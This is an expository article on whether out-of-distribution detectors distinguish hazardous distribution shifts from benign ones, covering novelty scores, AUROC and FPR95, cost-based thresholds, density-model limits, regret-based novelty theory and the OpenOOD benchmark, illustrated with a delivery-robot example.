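# Measuring whether out-of-distribution detectors separate hazardous shifts from benign ones

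## What an out-of-distribution detector reports, and what counts as a hazard

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A detector gives each input a novelty score, which rises as the input looks less like the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers want such alarms because most models produce an answer for any input. A food classifier, for example, will sort a selfie into one of its food categories. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to 2017 and takes self-driving as a typical case, where the car should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data.

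The driver wants a warning of danger, but an out-of-distribution detector reports novelty. Novelty is an imperfect proxy for danger because many new things are harmless and some familiar things are dangerous. Measuring how well novelty predicts danger requires a definition of danger, and most of the field's standard tests define only novelty.

### Score, threshold and alarm

A detector sits on top of a model that is already doing some other job. In the notation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods under one protocol, the model is $f$, the input is $x$, and the detector $G$ is the rule

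$$G(x;f) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (alarm)} & \text{if } S(x;f) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (no alarm)} & \text{if } S(x;f) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the function that computes the novelty score and $\lambda$ is the threshold.

The simplest common score comes from a classifier's outputs. The classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, $z_c$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to 1: $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest probability as a sign of familiarity, so one minus that probability can serve as a novelty score. Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.94 and a novelty score of 0.06, while outputs of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give 0.51 and 0.49. On its own, the maximum probability is a poor guide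 to confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its maximum probability averaged 91%. Most real digits had even higher maximum probabilities, so comparing this value across inputs still helped distinguish digits from noise.

A second family of scores looks inside the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the layer just before the output, which represents each image as a list of features $f(x)$. They compute the average feature list $\mu_c$ for every class, plus one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features vary and which of them vary together. The novelty score is then the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

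$$d(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in features that vary more in the training data. A gap of 6 adds 9 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 2, but only 1 if it is 6. Lee and colleagues preferred distance to softmax probability because the softmax probability can be high for an input that is far from every class, as long as the input is also far from the boundary between them.

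In one test, Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, as the familiar images and photographs of house numbers as the novel ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, maximum softmax probability flagged 32% of the house numbers, a distance-based detector flagged 55%, and a version of that detector with two refinements flagged 96%. Zhang and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on test images, so the 96% is probably too high.

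Detectors for robots and game-playing agents often have no classes to work with. They can instead use a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next, given its actions. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) predicts the next 15 time steps and averages the absolute gap between prediction and measurement over those steps and all state variables. It also computes a gap for the reward, the number that the agent learns to maximise, because the observation gap alone does not capture how a change affects the task. Either gap triggers an alarm when it lies more than three standard deviations from its running mean. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) divides the error by the spread that the world model predicted, so an error counts for less where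 the predicted spread was wide. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) compares two of the model's internal predictions, one made with the new camera image and one without it.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) sets it using only normal runs. The method, conformal prediction, takes the highest smoothed score from each run in a held-out set and places the threshold so that at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of such runs would exceed it. This guarantees the false-alarm rate as long as later normal runs come from the same source, but Ward and colleagues concede that worn hardware or drifting sensors break that condition. The method does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

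Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that benchmarks often make the task easier by setting a new threshold for each collection of novel images. A system in use has one threshold for everything. When they fixed the threshold of one CIFAR-10 detector so that 5% of familiar images raised an alarm, it missed 4% of the novel images from one collection, 11% from another, and 51% from a collection of house numbers.

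### Kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and its training data. Yang and colleagues describe data as pairs of an input $X$ and a correct label $Y$, drawn from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, and distinguish two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes but the labels stay within the classes in the training data, as when a photo of a dog is blurred. Under semantic shift, the label distribution $P(Y)$ also changes because classes absent from training appear, as when a classifier trained only on domestic animals receives a photo of a wolf.

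Researchers also grade novel inputs by how far they lie from the training data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives wolves as an example of near-OOD inputs for a classifier that knows dogs, while far-OOD classes are distant in meaning. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put photographs of other objects in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. Definitions vary. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "near" only for datasets that differ just in their classes, and "far" for those that also look different. ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes have no obvious ordering by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sort the novel datasets for it by how badly existing detectors do on them, which makes near-OOD inputs the hard ones by definition.

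None of these definitions involves harm. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and wrote their own, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. The quantity a detector should then minimise is called "open space risk", but it is the share of novel inputs among those the detector accepts, regardless of what those inputs go on to cause.

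### Scoring the detector

To grade a detector, an evaluator runs it on inputs that already carry a label, positive or negative. In the usual test the novel inputs are the positives. Every threshold then gives two rates: the true positive rate, which is the share of positives that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate, which is the share of negatives that do. Suppose three novel inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives these rates:

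| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it, AUROC, is ¼ × ⅓ + ¾ × 1 = 0.83 here. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative. The novel input scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a novel and a familiar input (four pairs with the novel input scored 0.9, three with the one scored 0.6 and three with the one scored 0.4), which again gives 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so two detectors with equal AUROC can differ a good deal in how much a badly placed threshold hurts them.

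FPR95 is the share of negatives flagged at the threshold that catches at least 95% of the positives. With only three positives, reaching 95% means catching all of them. That puts the threshold at 0.4, where one familiar input in four is flagged, so FPR95 is 25%.

Precision is the share of alarms that are true positives. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured each time the falling threshold reaches another positive. Here those values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so average precision is 0.81. Papers often report it as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC and FPR95, it depends on how common the positives are, which matters to an operator who has to answer every alarm. If each familiar input in the example appeared ten times with the same score, AUROC would stay at 0.83 and FPR95 at 25%, but average precision would drop to 0.47.

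Papers differ on which inputs they count as positives, so their results need some care to compare. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses familiar images, while Zhang and colleagues use novel ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 is not. For the seven scores above, FPR95 is 25% with novel inputs as positives and 67% with familiar inputs as positives, because accepting every familiar input also lets through the novel inputs at 0.6 and 0.4. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each version under the same name, and some that never state which one they use.

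### Hazardous and benign shifts

AUROC can be computed for any division of inputs into positives and negatives. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the same AUROC formula for detecting novel inputs and for detecting a model's mistakes, with only the label changed. To measure how well a detector identifies hazards, an evaluator therefore needs a hazard label, which is the ground truth about whether an input, run or shift is hazardous.

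Such a label needs a system, a task and a tolerance. Let $H$ be the harm that the system causes while doing the task, in whatever unit suits the case (injuries, money, failed deliveries), let $P$ be the training conditions and $Q$ the conditions after the shift. The shift is hazardous if

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] - \mathbb{E}_P[H] > \tau$$

and benign otherwise, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. People set $\tau$; no dataset contains it. For a single input the question is how much harm to expect when this system meets it and acts as it normally would.

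The same shift can be hazardous or benign depending on the system and its task. Nightfall alters almost every pixel that a camera receives, which may be hazardous for a delivery robot that steers by camera but benign for one that steers by laser ranging. A robot that stops and waits for daylight does little harm if it is carrying a pizza, but perhaps a great deal if it is carrying a blood sample. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that most image classifiers should cope with covariate shift, but that developers of medical imaging models may want them to refuse any input that departs from the training data.

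Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a small self-driving model car to reduce its grip. The car's reward, which rose with speed and fell with collisions, dropped by around 20%, and the car occasionally spun out in corners. The averaged observation gap barely moved, because the world model now predicted only one variable badly, the car's rate of turning, and averaging hid the error. With further training the car settled on a slightly slower pace that avoided the slipping, so the same loss of grip did less harm. In a simulated walking figure, halving the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint left some runs almost unaffected and severely impaired others. Reward is only a rough substitute for harm, but a novelty alarm needs some link to consequences. Domberg and Schildbach assume this link, reasoning that the policy learned from the same data as the world model and so should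 be unsure wherever the world model predicts badly.

Consider, then, a delivery robot whose makers trained it on dry daytime pavements, and an operator who tolerates late parcels but no injuries and no wrecked robots. Four things it may meet fill a two-by-two table:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Ordinary kerb | Child stepping out between parked cars |
| **Novel** | Snow-covered bench | Open manhole |

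The robot encountered children in training, but it still cannot always stop in time for them. It has never seen a snow-covered bench or an open manhole. It steers round the bench as it would any large object, but mistakes the manhole for a patch of tarmac.

A novelty score is meant to separate familiar inputs from novel ones, which are the rows of this table, but the operator needs to tell the hazardous column from the harmless one. Missing the child shouldn't count against an OOD detector, because the child is a familiar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assigns mistakes on familiar data to a separate task, misclassification detection. The bench and the manhole are both novel, so the detector should flag both, but the operator also needs it to score the manhole higher. An AUROC with hazardous novel inputs as positives and harmless novel inputs as negatives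 measures this. It can be 0.5 even for a detector that always distinguishes both kinds from an ordinary kerb, and an AUROC that pools all novel inputs as positives would hide that failure.

The hazard labels for such a test can come from several sources. The easiest method is to label every image from one dataset safe and every image from another hazardous. Evaluators can also label an input hazardous if the model under test gets it wrong. For a robot or a simulated agent, they can record a whole run and label it by its outcome, such as a fall, a collision or a loss of reward. People or a second model can also judge how dangerous an input is. Accident reports, operators' interventions and complaints provide labels from real use, but only after the system has met the hazard.

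## What the definitions alone show about novelty scores and harm

Some facts about novelty scores follow from the definitions alone, without the effort of collecting hazard labels. One concerns the AUROC that benchmarks usually report, which counts all novel inputs, hazardous or benign, as positives.

### What a pooled AUROC averages

Suppose that a share $p$ of the novel inputs in a test is hazardous and the rest is benign. Let $n$ be a random novel input and $f$ a random familiar one. With probability $p$ the novel input is a hazardous one, $h$, and otherwise it is a benign one, $b$, so the pooled AUROC is

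$$\Pr[S(n)>S(f)] = p\,\Pr[S(h)>S(f)] + (1-p)\,\Pr[S(b)>S(f)]$$

The second term rises when the detector scores a snow-covered bench above an ordinary kerb, which does not help an operator worried about injuries and wrecked robots. When few novel inputs are hazardous, this term has most of the weight. The probability that a hazardous novel input outscores a benign one, $\Pr[S(h)>S(b)]$, does not appear in the expression.

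Suppose a test has 900 familiar inputs, all harmless, 80 benign novel inputs and 20 hazardous novel inputs, so $p$ is 0.2. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Detector A's mean scores for the three groups are 0, 3 and 3, so it detects novelty well but cannot separate hazardous novel inputs from benign ones. Detector B's means are 0, 0.5 and 3, so it scores benign novel inputs only slightly higher than familiar ones. The difference between two independent scores is normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC for two groups whose means differ by $\delta$ is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

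| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, hazardous novel against familiar | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, benign novel against familiar | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Pooled AUROC, all novel against familiar | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| AUROC, hazardous novel against benign novel | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| FPR95, all novel inputs as positives | 9% | 85% |

A benchmark would rank A far above B. B's FPR95 is very high because most novel inputs here are benign, and B scores those almost the same as familiar ones. To flag 95% of all the novel inputs, B's threshold has to fall to about −1.03, which is below most of the familiar scores.

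The operator's view is different. Set the threshold at 1.355, where each detector catches 95% of the hazards:

| Alarms at threshold 1.355 | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| On 900 familiar inputs | 79 | 79 |
| On 80 benign novel inputs | 76 | 16 |
| On 20 hazardous novel inputs | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 174 | 114 |

Detectors A and B both catch 19 of the 20 hazards, but A's operator has to answer 60 more alarms. About one in nine of A's alarms is for a hazard, compared with about one in six of B's.

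Pooled AUROC can even rise as the detector becomes less useful to the operator. If A's mean score for benign novel inputs rose from 3 to 6, its pooled AUROC would rise to 0.997, while its AUROC for hazardous against benign inputs would fall to 0.02. Pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of novel inputs the test's designers chose. If 80% of the novel inputs were hazardous instead of 20%, B's pooled AUROC would be 0.91, with no change to the detector.

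None of this makes the pooled AUROC a bad measure of novelty detection. An engineer looking for unusual images to add to a training set would be right to choose A.

### The ideal novelty score

It is tempting to think that a good enough novelty detector would close the gap. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out what the ideal score for the benchmark would be. A probability density describes how thickly a distribution's inputs lie around a point $x$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, the score that catches the most novel inputs at every false positive rate is the ratio

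$$\frac{d_{\text{novel}}(x)}{d_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

of the two densities. Neither the model's predictions nor the losses they cause enter into it. Putting different prices on missed novelty and on false alarms moves the threshold but leaves the ratio alone.

For detecting hazards, the same lemma gives a different ideal score, $d_{\text{hazardous}}(x)/d_{\text{harmless}}(x)$, where the harmless inputs include benign novel ones. A snow-covered bench scores high on the earlier ratio and low on this one.

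Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a one-dimensional regression problem in which they know the true function, the noise and the training density. The function oscillates rapidly in one region, training points are sparse in another, and the noise is heavy in a third. They select 20% of the inputs with each of several ideal scores. The ideal novelty score selects the region with few training points, and the ideal score for total error selects the noisy region. The ideal score for regret, which is a model's error beyond that of the best possible predictor, selects the places where the fitted curve is wrong.

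They also compared fourteen real methods. To estimate the best possible predictor, and from that each model's regret, they used the spread of labels in CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They ranked the methods by how well each picks out high-regret images, and again by AUROC for detecting novel images. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, the two rankings correlated at 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images, but two regret rankings made with different random seeds correlated at 0.93.

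The disagreement was weaker elsewhere. The correlations were 0.64 and 0.47 on face photographs labelled with apparent age, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 with two other ways of measuring loss on CIFAR-10H. The regret in these comparisons also comes only from familiar images. The results are good evidence that finding novelty and finding avoidable error are separate skills, but the experiments do not compare hazardous novel inputs with benign ones.

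### What each mistake costs

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let $\pi$ be the base rate of hazards among all inputs, $C_m$ the cost of a missed hazard and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. With hazards as the positives, the expected cost per input at threshold $\lambda$ is

$$C(\lambda) = \pi\,C_m\,[1-\text{TPR}(\lambda)] + (1-\pi)\,C_f\,\text{FPR}(\lambda)$$

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with the costs rescaled to add up to 1. It assigns a loss to every alarm, correct or false, because the robot stops either way. $C_m$ is therefore the loss from an unnoticed hazard minus the loss from the alarm that would have prevented it.

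Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile as long as the inputs it newly flags are hazardous often enough. The best threshold lies where the odds that an input with that score is hazardous equal $C_f/C_m$. If a missed hazard costs as much as 100 false alarms, the detector should flag anything whose odds of being hazardous are better than 1 to 100. Four changes follow:

- A higher $C_m$ lowers the best threshold.
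- A higher $C_f$ raises it.
- More frequent hazards lower it.
- Rarer hazards raise it.

For the two detectors above, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit, the cheapest settings per 1,000 inputs are:

| Cost of a missed hazard | A: best threshold | A: total cost | B: best threshold | B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no alarms | 60 | 2.48 | 26 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 118 | 2.07 | 57 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 252 | 1.28 | 193 |
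| 1,000 | 0.47 | 481 | 0.50 | 442 |

In the first row, A's operator should switch the detector off. Even at A's highest scores, the odds that the input is hazardous never exceed 20 to 80, so an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. B's advantage shrinks in the lower rows. When a missed hazard is far worse than a false alarm, A is nearly as good as B, because the best threshold is so low that familiar inputs cause most of the alarms, and the two detectors treat familiar inputs alike.

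The base rate of hazards affects the choice of threshold in the same way as the cost of a missed hazard. If the 980 harmless inputs came with 2 hazards instead of 20, the thresholds to use when a missed hazard costs 100 would be those in the row for 10.

The AUROC for hazards against all harmless inputs is 0.94 for A and 0.98 for B in every row of this table. It correctly ranks B above A, but it stays the same while the best threshold moves by 1.7 or more. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC because it "sidesteps" the choice of a threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed replacing it with the area under the threshold curve, which also penalises a detector for leaving familiar and novel scores close together. This metric is more sensitive to a badly placed threshold, but its labels still mark only novelty, so B would probably score worse on it than A.

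Flores and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand's result that, for a model whose scores are accurate probabilities, AUROC is a rescaled average of the expected cost over many cost ratios. The weight on each ratio depends on how often the model outputs the corresponding probability, so the model's scores determine how heavily a missed hazard counts. Flores and colleagues would instead average the cost over the range of ratios that people consider plausible. They still recommend AUROC for operators who can act on only a limited number of alarms but do not yet know how many.

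In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, the same detector scored best on both AUROC and FPR95 for eight of the nine kinds of injected anomaly. Both measures are computed from the same labels, so their agreement does not show whether the chosen detector responds to danger.

Two assumptions limit the cost formula here. Flores and colleagues assume the base rate is the same in training and in use, but a shift may well change it. For example, nightfall can make a rare hazard common. Their simplest rule, which sets the threshold equal to the cost ratio, also requires the score to be a probability of hazard. A novelty score is not such a probability, and converting it into one requires hazard labels.

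### How the description of an input changes its novelty

Some detectors estimate a probability density from the training data and treat low density as a sign of novelty. In a well-known failure, models fitted to CIFAR-10 assign higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density estimate would not be enough to detect novelty reliably, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the input.

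If $g$ is an invertible function that re-describes the input $x$, no information is lost, but the density changes:

$$d_{g(X)}(g(x)) = \frac{d_X(x)}{|J_g(x)|}$$

Here $|J_g(x)|$, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, is the factor by which $g$ scales volume near $x$. The density falls where $g$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose the obstacles in a delivery robot's training data are spread evenly over distances from 1 to 10 metres. In terms of distance $r$, the density is 1/9 throughout, so no distance looks more novel than another. A stereo camera measures something proportional to $1/r$, and in terms of $1/r$ the density is $r^2/9$, which is 0.11 at 1 metre and 11.1 at 10 metres, so nearby obstacles look the most novel. In terms of $r^2$ the density is $1/(18r)$, so distant obstacles look the most novel. A detector with a perfect density model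 would therefore score the same obstacles in three different ways, and only the version using $1/r$ would give the nearest obstacle, presumably the most dangerous, the highest novelty score.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is nearly unlimited. For any continuous function $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, stretching a single coordinate at the rate $d_X(x)/s(x)$ gives new coordinates in which the density at every point is $s(x)$, because the original density cancels. Setting $s$ to a constant makes every input equally dense. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of one normal and one anomalous point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

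They also give an example with ordinary pixel values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a large range of colours. About one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with each group packed into a small range. The white pixels stand out to a human eye, but their density equals that of the black pixels, because the black pixels spread over a range a thousand times larger. A density threshold therefore flags only the grey pixels.

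The result of a typicality test also depends on how the inputs are described. Samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution almost never fall near its centre, although the density is highest there. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging inputs whose log density is far from the average. In a description that makes the density constant, every input has the average log density, so the test flags none of them.

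The argument also applies to the Mahalanobis distance that Lee and colleagues used. Up to constants, this distance is the negative log density of a normal distribution fitted to one layer's features, so choosing a layer means choosing a description.

A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because both densities pick up the same factor $|J_g(x)|$, which cancels, so the ratio is the same in every description. Le Lan and Dinh see this as a promising way forward, and Zhang and Wischik defend the ratio as a principled score in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. However, someone has to specify the second distribution, which means stating what the alarms are for. An operator who puts hazardous inputs in the numerator gets a hazard score, but then needs examples of hazards or assumptions about what they look like.

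Any score for single inputs needs some assumption about the shifts it will face, whether or not it comes from a density model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no such score can beat chance against every possible shift. A score reduces each input to one number, and many different inputs share the same number. The score therefore cannot detect a shift that changes which of those inputs appear but not how often each number occurs. Suppose a robot's training data contains ten kinds of street, equally common and equal in probability density, and its operator sends it to a district that has only the most dangerous kind. The density scores have the same distribution as before, but the expected harm is higher.

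Le Lan and Dinh support their argument with the principle that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same answer under any invertible re-description of the data. In a review of the paper, appliedAI TransferLab reports that reviewers for a machine-learning conference rejected an earlier submission mainly because they disagreed with this principle, and it sides with the reviewers. Any well-behaved distribution can be re-described as a uniform one, so a detector that obeyed the principle and learned only from normal data could not learn where the anomalies lie. A useful detector therefore has to rely on how the data are described. According to TransferLab, low density is a reasonable sign of an anomaly when anomalies mostly fall outside the normal region, are rare, and do not cluster together. The last condition is doubtful for hazards, since hazards of the same kind, such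 as open manholes, can look much alike.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so a correct model would give house numbers a density of zero, and the observed failures come from estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the images makes the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions overlap.

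A perfect density model of the kind Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe would not help an operator much, whoever is right about the failures. It would give the bench and the manhole the same density, zero. Its AUROC would be 1 for novel against familiar inputs but exactly 0.5 for hazardous against benign novel inputs, which makes it an extreme version of detector A.

### Novelty defined together with regret

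Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, bring consequences into the definition of novelty. They separate three things: the state of the world $w$, the observation that the sensors make of it, and the internal state in which the observation leaves the agent. A function $D_w$ measures how dissimilar two world states are for the purposes of a given task. A new state $w'$ is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold $\delta_w$ from everything in the record $E$ of past experience:

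$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

Observation novelty has the same form, with a dissimilarity measured on what the sensors deliver. Agent novelty occurs when the agent itself fails to match the input to any state it knows, or recognises it as new. The three can come apart, as these cases for the delivery robot show:

| Case | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Boult and colleagues' term |
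|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered bench that the robot flags as new | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous |
| Open manhole that it takes for tarmac | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored |
| Black ice that its camera cannot see | Yes | No | No | Imperceptible |
| Ordinary street through a cracked lens | No | Yes | Yes | Faux |

The theory then adds regret. For an action $a$ in world state $w$, with loss $\ell$ and best available action $a^*$,

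$$R(w,a) = \ell(w,a) - \ell(w,a^*)$$

World regret measures an action against everything that is true of the world, while perceptual regret measures it against the best that an agent could have done with the same observations. Boult and colleagues call a novelty managed if it causes almost no regret, and a nuisance novelty if its world regret and perceptual regret differ greatly.

Black ice fits this last description. The robot should have slowed down, so world regret is high, but driving on was a sensible response to the camera image, so perceptual regret is low. The opposite can also happen. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applies the theory to software that transcribes handwritten pages, and its example of a nuisance novelty is a stain that the software keeps mistaking for a letter, although the stain has little bearing on what is on the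 page. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid cases where the two regrets disagree, or to allow for them in their metrics. A detector that works from camera images cannot reasonably be expected to flag black ice, yet if hazard labels were based on world regret, every patch would count as a miss.

Boult and colleagues tested the ideas on CartPole, a simple simulation in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Their agent predicts the result of each push from an internal model of the physics and picks the better one. They changed the physics without updating that model and measured the gap between predicted and actual states, much as a detector based on a world model does. The gap widened both when they changed the strength of the agent's push and when they added a steady sideways force. The agent did just as well across a wide range of push strengths,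 gravities and pole lengths, despite its wrong predictions, but did worse as the sideways force grew. CartPole is a tiny problem and the agent was close to ideal, but the result shows that prediction error can rise for both benign and harmful changes.

However, regret can be zero even when the task fails completely. In the same simulation, if a sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole falls even when the agent takes the best action. Regret is therefore zero, though an operator would want an alarm. If the agent could call for help, that would be the best action, and regret for not calling would be high. So whether a disaster counts as a hazard under regret depends on which actions the evaluator includes. Defining a hazardous shift by the rise in expected harm avoids this dependence, but it can also count harm that no alarm could have prevented.

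### Who supplies the regret function

Someone outside the agent has to compute world regret. Boult and colleagues write that only an oracle, meaning something with access to the ground truth, can do this, and that the risk of an unknown item becomes clear only after the fact. They add that an agent's own estimate can be wrong even when it knows the outcome, since a good decision made with limited information can still turn out badly. They also warn against fixing in advance what matters to a task, because new situations may affect the task in unpredictable ways.

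In practice the oracle is a dataset or a simulator, and a person chose its scoring rule. Prijatelj and colleagues take the correct transcriptions as ground truth and measure world regret by a standard such as the share of characters that the software gets wrong. That standard gives a misread digit in a medicine dose the same weight as a misread letter in a greeting. A pharmacist would want a different standard, and a novelty that is managed under the original could be hazardous under the pharmacist's. In CartPole the loss is 1 if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart runs off its track, and 0 otherwise. This is uncontroversial for a toy problem, but an operator who has to weigh late parcels against injuries has no ready-made loss function.

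How closely novelty and harm are related in real systems has to be measured. They may often go together, as Domberg and Schildbach assume. If most benign shifts in some setting also received low novelty scores, the detector's pooled AUROC would be a fair guide to how well it detects dangerous shifts. In an early test, however, *CURE-OOD* (2026) found only a weak association between how well a detector recognised a change and how much that change hurt a model's predictions. The models predicted patients' survival from medical scans, and the changes were to scanner settings such as slice thickness and exposure time. The comparison covers one medical task, and too few combinations of task and scanner setting to support a conclusion about novelty detectors in general.

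Several quantities in the formulas above have to come from data. The share $p$ and the base rate $\pi$ depend on where a system is used, and the costs depend on who bears them. Only an experiment can show whether a given detector resembles A or B. One design gives a classifier a perfect novelty detector and counts the mistakes that the detector does not flag. Another monitors a deployed system's losses and raises an alarm once they exceed a tolerance.

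## Benchmarks that label images by the dataset they come from

Most published tests of out-of-distribution detectors need nobody to judge a single image. The evaluator takes two existing image collections, calls one familiar and the other novel, and checks whether the detector can tell them apart. For CIFAR-10, the procedure that Zhang and colleagues follow in OpenOOD v1.5 goes like this:

1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
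2. Label 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which the classifier has never seen, as familiar.
3. Take a dataset with different classes, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, and label all its images as novel.
4. Give every image a novelty score and compute the AUROC, with novel images as the positives.
5. Repeat with other novel datasets and average the results.

The third step needs some care because datasets overlap. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one novel dataset and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with CIFAR's classes.

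The resulting label records where an image came from, but not what the classifier does with it or what happens as a result. An alarm on a novel image always counts as a success, however harmless the image, and an alarm on a familiar image always counts as a false alarm, even if the classifier gets the image wrong. When the familiar dataset is ImageNet, the standard classifier gets 24% of the familiar test images wrong.

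### Scores in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 runs this procedure with four in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), ImageNet-1K, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the two ImageNet versions, the far-OOD images are plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and varied web photographs from OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues compute AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, but their main results are AUROCs averaged over the datasets in each group, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one.

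These are far-OOD AUROCs for four of the detectors. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance between an image's features and those of the most similar training images. ASH alters the network's internal activations before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
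| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

No method scores best on every benchmark. ASH does best of the four on ImageNet-1K and worst on CIFAR-10, where the softmax baseline beats it easily. Near-OOD scores are generally lower than far-OOD scores. These figures date from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues keep a public leaderboard open to new entries, so newer detectors may well score higher, but their scores would still be based on labels that record which dataset an image came from.

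Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call a full-spectrum test, which adds covariate-shifted images of ImageNet's classes to the images a detector should treat as familiar. Some are corrupted, with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. Others show the classes in a different style, and a third group comes from a later attempt to collect a matching test set. The novel images stay the same. A detector gets a lower result if it rates a blurred dog as more novel than an object of an unknown class.

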